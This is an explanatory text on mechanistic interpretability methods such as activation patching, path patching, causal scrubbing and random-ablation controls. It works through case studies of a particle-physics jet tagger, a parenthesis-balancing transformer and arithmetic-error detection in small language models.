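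Necessity and sufficiency therefore depend on what else is present. At the lower threshold, neither cue is necessary, yet the sorter uses both. Patching in both directions shows this, and removing both cues together shows that at least one of them matters. The logit difference can also reveal these effects if it equals $S$ minus the threshold, because each single-cue patch in the table then changes it by 1. But if a later component turns $S$ into a firm "Yes" or "No", patches that don't change the answer won't noticeably change the logit difference either.

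Heads in GPT-2 small show both patterns. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched them in both directions between indirect-object prompts and prompts with three different names. Inserting the output of one name-mover head raised the logit difference by 2.58, while removing it lowered the difference by only 0.29. The duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads had almost no effect when inserted one at a time, but all nine ranked in the top 26 when removed. These early heads supply the evidence about repetition, so a search using only insertion would have missed nearly all of that stage.

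### Direct and indirect effects

Patching a component also changes what later components compute from it. The total effect is the change in the answer when all later components are allowed to change too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) splits the total effect into a direct effect, which goes through the residual stream to the output, and an indirect effect, which goes through later components. An evidence head should have a small direct effect and a large indirect one. But the indirect effect could go through any later component, including ones outside the hypothesized circuit.

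Path patching tests one connection at a time. To test whether a negation head affects the answer through a particular decision head, the procedure of Wang and colleagues would be:

1. Run the model on "not good" and on "very good", and save the outputs of all heads.
2. Run "not good" again with the negation head's output from "very good", while freezing every other head at its "not good" value. Record what the decision head would now write.
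3. Run "not good" once more with the negation head back to normal, but make the decision head write the recorded output. Any change in the answer comes from this connection.

Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute in the second step, so their paths skip other heads but can still pass through MLPs.

A precise test can show that a familiar explanation is incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the strict version, the induction heads get their keys from the previous-token head and everything else directly from the tokens. This version scored 28.2%, where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter and 100% matches the full model's loss on every example. The score rose to 48.6% when they let the induction heads also use what other first-layer heads write about the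 same tokens. Causal scrubbing is a related way to test a whole hypothesis at once.

### The link between the stages

To test whether the evidence works mainly through the decision stage, the researcher removes it, restores the decision components' normal outputs, and sees whether the answer returns. The opposite test leaves the evidence in place but gives the decision components the outputs they produced without it. With invented numbers for "The soup was not good", the results might be:

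| Evidence | Decision components' outputs | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Normal | 3.0 |
| Removed | Free to respond | −2.0 |
| Removed | Restored to normal | 2.5 |
| Present | As when the evidence was missing | −1.5 |

Removing the evidence lowers the output by 5.0. Restoring the decision stage recovers 4.5 of that, or 90%. When the decision stage is held at its no-evidence outputs, the evidence still adds 0.5, which must reach the output without passing through that stage. If restoring the decision stage had not recovered the output, the evidence might take another route, or the decision components might need other signals alongside their own.

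A successful restoration isn't enough by itself, because a late component's normal output already reflects everything computed before it. Restoring the entire residual stream just before the output, for example, would bring back any answer. The researcher should therefore compare the result with restoring equally large sets of other late components. The researcher should also check that path patching from the evidence heads to the decision components changes the answer, to confirm that the restored signal depends on this evidence.

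### Why effects need not add up

In the invented table, the parts through and around the decision stage add up to the total of 5.0. This need not happen in a nonlinear model. With $Y_{11}$ for the result when two signals are both present, $Y_{00}$ when both are absent, and $Y_{10}$ and $Y_{01}$ when only one is present, the interaction is

$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

If "Yes" counts as 1 and "No" as 0, the two-cue sorter has $I = 1-1-1+0 = -1$ at a threshold of 0.5, because inserting both cues has the same effect, 1, as inserting either one alone. At a threshold of 1.5, $I = 1-0-0+0 = +1$, because the cues have an effect only when both are inserted.

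*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect in GPT-2 on a test of gender bias. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that this happened because the paired prompts differed by a single pronoun, and interactions are small when the two runs have similar activations. Interactions vanish if the later layers respond linearly. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts also differ by one word, insertion and removal ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). For the indirect-object task with three-name partners, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

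The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect if one is measured by removal and the other by insertion, as in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022). The indirect effect then includes the interaction, which is easy to overlook.

Groups of heads also interact. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit with outputs from three-name prompts, the logit difference fell by about 4.8, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference while the circuit works, but lower it, favouring the wrong name, once the circuit is disabled.

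### Comparison with random heads

Removing almost any group of heads does some damage, so removing a proposed stage should do more damage than removing random sets of the same size from the same layers. Huang chose the five heads whose zero ablation most hurt GPT-2 small on half of the copying examples, then tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets matched the chosen five. However, the heads were not clearly specific to copying, because the amount by which they affected copying more than arithmetic was only weakly unusual among random sets ($p = 0.078$), and less so in a larger run ($p = 0.274$).

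Xu grouped heads that tended to attend to the same inputs, then compared the effect of removing each group with that of removing five random sets of heads. Four groups in two ordinary models passed this test, one of them only weakly. In OLMo 1B, zero-ablating a group of ten heads cut accuracy on natural text from 27.8% to 10.4%, while ablating any of the random sets slightly lowered the loss. The fifth group was 22 heads in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Removing this group improved the model's predictions, even though the grouping had passed a statistical test. Five random sets is a small comparison, but an effect in the wrong direction counts against the proposed circuit regardless of the number of sets.

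The comparison also needs a model that can do the task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating two heads in OLMo 1B removes most of its ability to continue repeated sequences, and that no random pair from the same layers has the same effect. But the model's accuracy was only 1% before the ablation and 0.05% after it, so there was very little behaviour to explain.

Even if ablating a circuit does clearly more damage than ablating random components, the circuit's components may simply matter for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, zero-ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one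 circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another.

A second yes-or-no question, such as whether a review mentions a waiter, is a good further control for a two-stage detector. The complaint and waiter detectors could reasonably share a decision stage, but if ablating the heads thought to carry evidence of complaints also ruins the answers about waiters, those heads are probably doing something more general.

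*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the search method on networks with randomised weights as a control. If the method finds equally convincing circuits there, its results on the trained model mean little.

### The jet tagger

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) applied most of this procedure to a detector from particle physics. A jet is a narrow spray of particles from a collision, and the model predicts whether a top quark produced it. The model has four particle-attention layers with four heads each, followed by two class-attention blocks that gather the result for the final classifier. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random top jet above a random ordinary one, is 0.979, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

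Rai and Ganguly first zero-ablated each of the 16 particle-attention heads in five models trained from different random seeds, and measured the fall in the average logit difference for top jets. The largest falls came from the second head of the first layer, L0H1 (1.49), and the fourth head of the second layer, L1H3 (1.47). The ranking hardly changed between seeds. This is surprising because heads in the same layer are interchangeable at the start of training, so their roles would be expected to vary between models. The measure leaves out ordinary jets, so a head that pushed every jet towards "top" would score well too.

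The researchers built a circuit from the six highest-ranked heads, with L0H1 as its main source, heads in the second layer as relays, and L3H3 in the last particle-attention layer as the readout. The evidence for these roles comes from patching one of the five models. They replaced the particles of each top jet with those of another jet, restored one head's original output at a time, and divided the change in logit difference by the gap between the original and altered runs. L0H1 scored +4.25, L3H3 scored +0.71, and the other four scored between −1.13 and −2.95.

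These scores look large only because the gap was tiny. Many of the replacement jets were top jets themselves, so the average logit difference barely changed, from 0.021 to 0.089. A score of 4.25 on this scale is a shift of 0.29 in the logit difference. The signs stayed the same when the researchers swapped whole jets instead, but inputs that barely change the answer are a poor basis for dividing heads into stages. Restoring L0H1 did change the outputs of the relay heads and L3H3, so L0H1 is connected to them, but the researchers didn't test whether the answer depends on that connection.

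The results for pairs of heads may contain an error. Rai and Ganguly report damage of 0.73 from ablating L0H1 and L0H2 together, but about 1.5 from ablating L0H1 alone. Their figures imply that ablating L0H2 alone also did 0.73, and in all four pairs from the same layer the joint damage equals that of one head alone. The most likely explanation is that the code switched off only one head of each pair. Rai and Ganguly interpret the joint damage being less than the sum as redundancy, but redundant heads should do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects, like the two cues at a threshold of 0.5. The pairs from different layers don't have this problem. Ablating L0H1 and L1H3 together did 2.57 of damage, compared with 3.01 for the sum of their separate effects, which fits a relay that partly depends on its source.

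To test sufficiency, Rai and Ganguly zero-ablated all the particle-attention heads outside the circuit. The remaining six heads gave an AUC of 0.953, which is 97.3% of the full model's AUC and about 94% of its advantage over chance (0.5). Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, but 8 of 200 did at least as well as the proposed circuit, so the circuit is good but not unique. When they added the circuit's heads one at a time, the fifth, L1H3, raised the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947, but they say they did not truly test whether all six are needed.

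Rai and Ganguly conclude that the particle-attention layers build the class signal and the first class-attention block mostly converts it into the form that the classifier uses. Probes trained separately at each layer reached an AUC of 0.918 before any attention, 0.971 after the first layer and 0.977 after the last particle-attention layer. The logit lens makes the decision look sudden, with an AUC of 0.111 after the last particle-attention layer and 0.973 after the first class-attention block. An AUC of 0.111 means that the lens ranks most pairs of jets the wrong way round, so the information is already present, but in a form that leads the final classifier to the wrong answer. Their head experiments covered only the particle-attention layers, so whether the first class-attention block also combines separate pieces of evidence remains untested.

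## Revising a hypothesis by experiment in a model that checks parentheses

The jet-tagger study assigned roles to heads but did not specify what each head computes. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had a more exact account of a much smaller detector, a transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues turned this account into a precise hypothesis, tested it and revised it several times.

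The model has three layers, each with two attention heads and an MLP, and takes strings of up to 40 parentheses. A marker precedes the first parenthesis, and a classifier reads the answer from the residual stream at that marker. The heads can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, unlike those in most language models. The training strings included some that had fooled other models, but Chan and colleagues tested only random strings. The model classifies 99.99% of these random strings correctly, and about 26% of them are balanced.

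### The proposed algorithm

A string can fail to balance because it has unequal numbers of `(` and `)`, or because they come in the wrong order. Both faults show up if one reads the string from right to left and keeps track of the proportion of opening parentheses. Let $p_i$ be that proportion from position $i$ to the end. A balanced string passes two tests:

$$\text{count test: } p_1 = 0.5, \qquad \text{horizon test: } p_i \le 0.5 \text{ for every } i.$$

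The second name comes from picturing the string as a path that rises at each `)` and falls at each `(`. In a balanced string, the path never drops below its starting level.

| String | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | Count test | Horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | pass | pass |
| `()))` | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fail | pass |
| `())(` | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | pass | fail |
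| `)(()` | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 | pass | fail |

Chan and colleagues assigned these calculations to parts of the model, numbering layers and heads from zero:

- Head 0.0, in the first layer, computes $p_i$ at each position.
- The MLPs in the first two layers turn each proportion into a pass or a fail. At position 1 they compute the count test, and at every position they compute the horizon test for that position.
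- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the count test from position 1 to the marker at the start.
- Head 2.1 gathers the horizon results from all positions and writes "balanced" or "unbalanced" at the marker.

For `())(`, head 0.0 writes the four proportions in the table. The MLPs mark position 1 as passing the count test and position 4 as failing the horizon test. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then push the answer towards "balanced", but head 2.1 outweighs them, so the model answers "unbalanced".

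Head 0.0 can compute a proportion because attention is an average. It attends roughly equally to its own position and all later ones, and it writes one vector, $h_{\text{open}}$, for each `(` and another, $h_{\text{close}}$, for each `)`. Its output is therefore about $p_i h_{\text{open}} + (1-p_i)h_{\text{close}}$. The two vectors point in nearly opposite directions (their cosine is −0.995), so this is close to

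$$\phi(p_i) = (2p_i - 1)\,\frac{h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{close}}}{2}.$$

The output points in one direction when there are more `(` than `)`, and in the other when there are more `)`. It is nearly zero when the counts are equal.

Head 0.0 and the early MLPs form a clear evidence stage. The decision stage is harder to locate because, on this account, no component combines the two tests. Three heads each add their own result to the residual stream, and a single "unbalanced" signal outweighs the rest, so the classifier outputs "balanced" only if both tests pass. The end of the circuit therefore resembles direct votes, though each vote depends on several earlier steps. Larger models may rely on votes too. *Failure by Interference* studied mistakes in balancing parentheses by language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. It found that many heads and neurons make predictions independently,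 some reliably and some not, and that errors occur when the unreliable ones contribute more.

Before testing the whole hypothesis, Chan and colleagues measured how much heads 2.0 and 2.1 directly shift the model's answer on each string. The results were as expected for balanced strings and for strings that fail only the count test. But head 2.0 shifted the answer towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that fail only the horizon test, although under the hypothesis it responds only to the count. Head 2.1 also shifted the answer towards "balanced" on some strings that fail both tests. The hypothesis was therefore roughly right, but partly wrong about what each head computes.

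### Causal scrubbing

If a head only reports whether a string passes the count test, it shouldn't matter which passing string the head receives. Causal scrubbing tests this kind of hypothesis. According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a short introduction to the method, a hypothesis defines which activations one can resample without affecting behaviour. The method then resamples all of them in a single run.

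The simplest version of the parenthesis hypothesis covers only the three late heads and what they report. To test it, the researchers:

1. Pick a random reference string, such as `(())`, and note the correct answer.
2. Run heads 1.0 and 2.0 on two other random strings that get the same result as the reference on the count test, such as `()()` and `)(()`.
3. Run head 2.1 on a random string that gets the same result on the horizon test, such as `()))`.
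4. Take everything else that reaches the classifier from one more random string.
5. Combine these outputs and compare the model's answer with the correct answer for the reference string.

The model never processes the reference string. Its answer should still be right, because each important head receives a string that is equivalent to the reference under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis also specifies where a head gets its information, the researchers apply the same procedure to the head's inputs, and to the inputs of those inputs. To give each path from input to output its own string, they rewrite the model as a tree in which every path has a separate copy of the input.

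They repeated this for 2,000 reference strings and averaged the loss, which is $-\ln q$ if the model gives the correct answer a probability of $q$. A confident correct answer costs almost nothing, an even guess costs 0.69 and a confident mistake costs a great deal. The score, which they call the percentage of loss recovered, is

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

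Here $L_{\text{model}} = 0.0003$ is the original model's loss, and $L_{\text{random}} = 4.30$ is the loss after shuffling its answers among the strings. The shuffled answers are still right 61% of the time, since most strings are unbalanced, but each wrong answer has a loss of about 11 because the model is so confident.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads report the count and horizon tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
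| The count heads also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The count heads get the proportion from head 0.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Head 0.0 encodes the proportion in one direction | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Head 2.1 combines a separate test at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with an adjusted proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Full hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The scores fall because each detail the researchers added required more swaps, which gave the hypothesis more ways to fail, not because they understood the model less. The bare claim that the model outputs whether the string balances recovers 100%, because swapping the final outputs of two balanced strings leaves the average loss unchanged.

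### The check on the first parenthesis

The first version of the hypothesis recovered 88%, a figure that didn't make its problem obvious. The scrubbed model answered "unbalanced" too readily, with a loss of 1.31 on balanced reference strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones.

The direct effects of head 2.0 suggested a reason, because among strings with equal counts of `(` and `)`, the head pushed those that start with `)` towards "unbalanced". In step 2 above, `)(()` replaces `(())` because both have equal counts, but head 2.0 apparently distinguishes between them.

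Chan and colleagues therefore changed the count test so that a string passes only if it has equal counts and starts with `(`. The loss on balanced strings halved to 0.65, the loss on unbalanced strings fell to 0.18, and the overall score rose to 93%.

This extra check is logically redundant. If a string has equal counts and starts with `)`, the rest of it has one more opening parenthesis than closing ones, so it already fails the horizon test at position 2. The check may still help a model that computes proportions imprecisely. In a string of 40 parentheses, the proportion of opening ones at position 2 would be 20/39, barely above half, and position 2 could be the only place where the string fails.

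A hypothesis with the wrong feature can score well if that feature usually agrees with the right one. Chan and colleagues say they could not have told from the first result alone that their hypothesis needed changing. They found the error by looking at which strings a head treats differently, then used the score to confirm that the new version was better.

### The link from head 0.0

The next version of the hypothesis added that heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend on head 0.0's output at position 1 and on whether the string starts with `(`. To test this, the researchers took each of these two inputs from a separate string that matched the reference on the relevant feature, and took the heads' other inputs from random strings. The score fell from 93% to 88%.

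To find out how much of that 88% depended on head 0.0, they replaced the head's output on this route with its output on a random string. The score fell by only four percentage points, to 84%. The difference is statistically significant, so the proportion from head 0.0 does matter to the count heads, but the 88% on its own would seem to be much stronger evidence for the link between the two stages than it is.

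The test strings are probably part of the reason. Many random strings that fail the count test also fail the horizon test, so head 2.1 can often detect them without the count heads. Strings such as `()))`, which fail only the count test, would show more clearly what the model loses without this link.

Chan and colleagues then tested how head 0.0 encodes the proportion. They split its output into $\phi(p_1)$, the value the formula predicts, and a remainder. They swapped the remainder freely between strings but swapped the predicted part only between strings with the same count result. The score stayed at 88%, so the count heads seem to need little from head 0.0 beyond this one direction. The unchanged score doesn't confirm that head 0.0 computes the right proportion for each string, because such an error would already have lowered the score in the previous test.

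### The horizon test

Head 2.1 proved harder to explain. The hypothesis was that it receives a pass or fail from each position and outputs "unbalanced" if any position fails. To test this, the researchers took its input at each position from a different string, which had to match the reference on the horizon test at that position. They also matched the length and last parenthesis at the end of the string, because they had found that this position carries information about the last parenthesis.

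The score was 77%, down from 93% for the version that treated head 2.1 as a single unit. Balanced strings had a loss of 3.61 and accounted for nearly all of the total loss. One misleading position is enough to make head 2.1 output "unbalanced", and in this test that can happen at up to 40 positions, so a hypothesis that is nearly right at each position can still do badly overall. For example, if each position had a 2% chance of carrying a false sign of failure, a balanced string of 40 would contain at least one such sign 55% of the time.

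The false signs came partly from head 0.0, which also gives some attention to earlier positions. In `((((()`, for example, the string from position 5 onward is `()`, so the true proportion of opening parentheses is 0.5 and the position should pass. But if head 0.0 puts 30% of its attention on the four opening parentheses before position 5, it computes $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$, and head 2.1 receives a false sign of failure from that position.

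Chan and colleagues replaced $p_i$ with an adjusted proportion that includes this leak:

$$p_{\text{adj},i} = b\,p_{\text{before}} + (1-b)\,p_{\text{from } i}.$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ is the proportion of parentheses before position $i$ that are opening, $p_{\text{from } i}$ is the same proportion from $i$ onwards (previously written $p_i$), and $b$ is the share of attention that goes to earlier positions. The value of $b$ was estimated from the head's attention pattern for each position and string length.

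The adjusted test still classifies every string correctly when combined with the count test. Suppose a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but more than half of those from position $i$ onwards are opening. Then fewer than half of the earlier ones are. The proportion of opening parentheses would be exactly half if all were weighted equally, but head 0.0 gives more weight to each of those from $i$ onwards, so its average is above half and the position correctly fails. If the counts are unequal, the adjusted test may be wrong, but the string fails the count test anyway.

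This change raised the score from 77% to 84%, and the improvement came from balanced strings. The original hypothesis had the right components in the right order but was wrong about the exact quantity that one of them passes on.

### A better score for a bad reason

The researchers also tried to improve the version of the hypothesis that scored 77% by adding detail about head 2.1's input. At each position, that input is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of the first two attention layers and the first two MLPs. They proposed that only the first attention layer and the two MLPs matter. When they took these three outputs together from one string and the rest of the input from a random string, the score rose to 81%. When they took each of the three from a separate string, it rose to 84%, matching the score with the adjusted proportion.

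A more specific hypothesis would normally score the same or worse, because it allows more swaps. But here the extra swaps diluted the false signs of failure. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of the permitted strings carry a false sign at some position. Each of three components supplies a third of the sign, and head 2.1 reacts to at least two thirds of it. If all three components come from the same string, head 2.1 reacts falsely 10% of the time. If they come from three different strings, at least two of the strings must carry the false sign, which happens 2.8% of the time. The score therefore improves even though the hypothesis is still wrong about what makes a position pass.

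Chan and colleagues rejected both improvements. They argue that if the three components carry only the pass-or-fail result, taking them from one string must be just as acceptable as taking them from three. They propose adding an adversary who searches the swaps that the hypothesis permits for those that make it do worst. Here, the adversary would choose to take the whole input at each position from a single string, which is the original test, so the score would go back to 77%.

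An adversary also helps with hypotheses that score well because their errors cancel. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings were already known. One program adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or −1, but wrongly adds 2 to the result. Consider the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last entry. Swapping that entry at random leaves the error at 2 half the time, removes it a quarter of the time and doubles it a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. Looking at individual lists reveals the problem, as would an adversary who always picked the most damaging swap.

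This kind of cancellation is less of a risk for the parenthesis checker, which makes so few mistakes that swaps can rarely improve its answers. Cancellation matters more for detectors with a high error rate.

A hypothesis can even add information that the model lacks. Chan and colleagues imagine a game in which a model must guess one bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code it can't compute. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in either kind of round. The best policy is to guess in easy rounds and say "I don't know" in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if the two kinds are equally common. Suppose someone claims that the model outputs the correct answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing replaces half of the hard rounds with easy ones in which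 the model happened to guess that same answer. The average rises to about 2.6 points, even though the model is no better at computing hashes.

The adversary only partly solves the problem, because Chan and colleagues had no general way to combine the adversary's objections with the original hypothesis when the two divide the model into different parts.

### The meaning of a score of 72%

The full hypothesis combined the one-direction account of head 0.0's signal to the count heads with the adjusted account of the horizon test, and it recovered 72%. Its loss of 1.22 is almost exactly the sum of the two parts' losses, 0.53 and 0.68, so their errors seem to add up without making each other much worse.

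A known omission from the hypothesis probably explains some of the loss. The researchers had early evidence that head 1.1 detects some horizon failures and writes the result at position 1, and that head 2.0 then carries it to the marker. This would explain why head 2.0 responded to strings that fail only the horizon test. The two kinds of evidence would also come together in head 2.0, making it more like a decision component than the researchers had supposed.

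#### A constant predictor does better

A predictor that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

$$-0.26\ln 0.26 - 0.74\ln 0.74 = 0.573.$$

On the scale that Chan and colleagues used, this constant predictor recovers about 87%, which is higher than the full hypothesis and both versions that break down the horizon test. The versions that trace the count test back to head 0.0 score slightly higher than the constant predictor, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in their scores.

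After publication, one of the researchers acknowledged this and agreed that the original table should have included the comparison. The researcher argued that the full hypothesis is still meaningful because scrubbing preserves the model's extreme confidence. When a swap leads to a wrong answer, the model gives it with near certainty and incurs a huge loss, which a constant, moderate prediction never does. The researcher expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs and shifting them by a fixed amount would give a much lower loss than the constant. A critic replied that, without very extensive justification, other people had no reason to care about results worse than a constant.

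The accuracy figures support the reply. Always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time but recognises none of the balanced strings. The scrubbed model is right 82% of the time, so it must recognise at least about 30% of them. The full hypothesis therefore preserves some of the model's ability to tell balanced strings from unbalanced ones. A detector with 82% accuracy, and with confidence that matched how often it was right, would have a loss below 0.5 on these strings.

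The 72% figure doesn't mean that the hypothesis explains 72% of the behaviour. Chan and colleagues warned that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction". They chose shuffled answers as the zero point because a hypothesis with no claims about the model would allow that shuffle. But a confident model scores so badly when its answers are shuffled that even a poor hypothesis can get a high percentage.

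The zero point also differs between studies. Chan and colleagues used the same method to test a standard account of induction heads in a small language model, and the account recovered 35%. Here 0% was the loss when only the induction heads ran on an unrelated text and the rest of the model worked normally. The difference in loss between 0% and 100% was just 0.053, so the 35% can't be compared with the 72% for the parenthesis checker.

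#### Later doubts

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the study, wrote a few months later that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret these numbers. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored around 95%. The team's explanations scored much lower, and he didn't know how to tell whether they were good enough to be useful or so incomplete that they were worthless.

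In a later review, he still considered the measure by far the most reasonable one available. He thought the work's main contribution was its negative results, which were part of why Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months later. By then he doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toy models.

He suggested using such scores while searching for an explanation, and then judging the explanation by what it helps people do, such as telling apart different mechanisms inside a model or constructing inputs that fool it. The parenthesis checker would be a good model on which to try constructing such inputs. Chan and colleagues thought that a more exact description of head 0.0's uneven attention could help predict which strings the model gets wrong, but they left that for future work.

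## Using layer order as evidence for two stages

The parenthesis checker has only three layers, so researchers could propose what each head computes. In larger models, researchers often know only roughly which components matter, but they can use layer order to test for two stages. If later components read the evidence at some layer, changing the evidence before that layer should change the answer, and changing it afterwards should not.

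Suppose that the review sorter reads "The soup was not good. Complaint?". A head in layer 4 adds the negation signal at "good", and a head in layer 14 copies the result to the last position. A researcher replaces the whole residual stream at one position with its value from the "very good" review, then lets the later layers run as usual. With invented numbers, the patch would produce this share of the full change from "Yes" to "No":

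| Patch applied after | At "good" | At the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Layer 8 | 95% | 0% |
| Layer 20 | 0% | 100% |

A patch can have no effect because it is too late or too early. At "good", the patch after layer 20 fails because the layer-14 head has already copied the evidence. The patch after layer 2 fails because the layer-4 head still attends to "not" in the review and adds the negation signal again.

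Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, describe a general form of this test called residual erasure. They replace the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average over many examples, and measure how much the model's output changes. Repeating this at every layer shows up to which layer the model keeps using each token. When Llama 3.1 8B solved a basic arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network and very little after that.

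A result like this isn't enough to establish two stages, because evidence that starts at "good" has to reach the last position at some layer even if a single head carries it there as a direct vote. Layer order is more useful for ruling out a hypothesis.

### Arithmetic errors

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) had language models judge whether worked solutions to short word problems were valid. In one problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 but concludes that Jane has 13 apples. The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", and the model should continue with "invalid". In other prompts, the sum was right but the conclusion was wrong. Each flawed prompt was paired with an error-free version. The researchers used eight templates, with 6,000 pairs for each template and kind of error, and every problem added two single-digit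 numbers to give a two-digit result.

Patching every connection separately would have taken too many runs, so they used edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once. An edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. If $z$ is the signal on an edge and $P$ is the logit difference between "invalid" and "valid", the edge's score is

$$\left|\,(z_{\text{flawed}} - z_{\text{sound}})\cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial z}\,\right|.$$

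The gradient $\partial P/\partial z$ is the rate at which $P$ changes with $z$ on the sound prompt. The method assumes that this rate stays constant over the whole swap, so it can miss an edge that leads to a threshold.

For each template, the researchers added the highest-scoring edges to a circuit until it reproduced between 99% and 101% of the full model's logit difference. The resulting circuits were small, with 100 to 900 edges, or less than 0.1% of the total. The close match to the full model isn't itself a finding, since the researchers stopped adding edges when they reached it. Most of the edges were in the middle layers, at the position of the number in the conclusion. A smaller group was in later layers at the last token, and mostly connected MLPs to the output. One would expect this pattern if the model gathered evidence at the number and made its decision at the last token.

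In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuits for the two kinds of error also overlapped. Of the 53 edges that all eight templates shared for errors in the conclusion, 49 were also in the circuit for errors in the sum. Those 49 alone kept about 80% of the logit difference for either kind of error.

#### Consistency heads

The attention patterns suggest that the evidence is whether corresponding digits match. One head in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B attends strongly from a digit in the conclusion to the corresponding digit in the stated sum if the two match, and weakly if they differ. With 16 in the sum and 13 in the conclusion, it attends strongly between the 1s and weakly from the 3 to the 6. Bertolazzi and colleagues call heads of this kind consistency heads. They found some in all four models they studied, along with heads that attend to digits that don't match.

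A consistency head compares the two stated numbers with each other but doesn't compare either with the true sum. If a solution contains the equation 5 + 8 = 16 and ends with Jane having 16 apples, the head behaves as it would for a correct solution, so a model that relies on such heads should miss the error. The researchers tested this prediction on new pairs of flawed and correct solutions. They counted a pair as correct only if the model rejected the flawed solution and accepted the correct one, so a model that always answers "valid" scores 0%.

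| Model | Error in the sum only | Error in the conclusion only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Accuracy fell sharply in every model, to 12.39% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. All four models completed the bare equations correctly every time, so an inability to add doesn't explain the drop.

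The researchers then patched six consistency heads in layers 12 and 13 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B. They ran the model on prompts with the same error in both places, but gave these heads the attention patterns from prompts with the error only in the sum. They used six randomly chosen heads as a comparison. Patching the consistency heads made the model much better at reporting the error, and Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that a few of these heads can control whether the model reports it.

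This is good evidence that a mismatch signal from these heads can produce the answer "invalid", but the test has two weaknesses. The researchers multiplied the patched attention by 3.1, so the heads received a stronger signal than they would normally produce. They also compared these heads with only one random set, whose heads were in layers 1, 4, 9, 10, 11 and 27. Several random sets from layers 12 and 13 would have tested whether the effect depends on these particular heads or just on their layers.

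#### A check that comes too early

Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the failure to the order of the layers. The circuits that compute the sum are mostly in higher layers than the consistency heads. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, a probe could read the correct sum from the residual stream only in the higher layers. Later tokens can't get the sum any sooner, because a head in layer 12 can read only the layer-12 state of earlier tokens. If the model computes the sum in layer 20, a token fifty words later can't use it before layer 21.

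If timing is the problem, supplying the sum earlier should help. The researchers added the layer 22 residual stream at the first digit of the stated sum to the layer 1 stream at the second digit. At the first digit of "16", the model is predicting the next digit, so its layer 22 state should contain the correct one, 3, although the prompt continues with 6. The intervention therefore makes the correct digit available before the consistency heads run. Accuracy on shared errors rose by about 81 percentage points in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and didn't fall much on prompts with an error only in the sum. The added state can't already encode that the second digit is wrong, because it comes from a position before that digit.

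On this account, changing the decision threshold wouldn't fix the detector. A correct solution and a consistently wrong one produce the same evidence in the consistency heads, so any threshold that rejects one also rejects the other.

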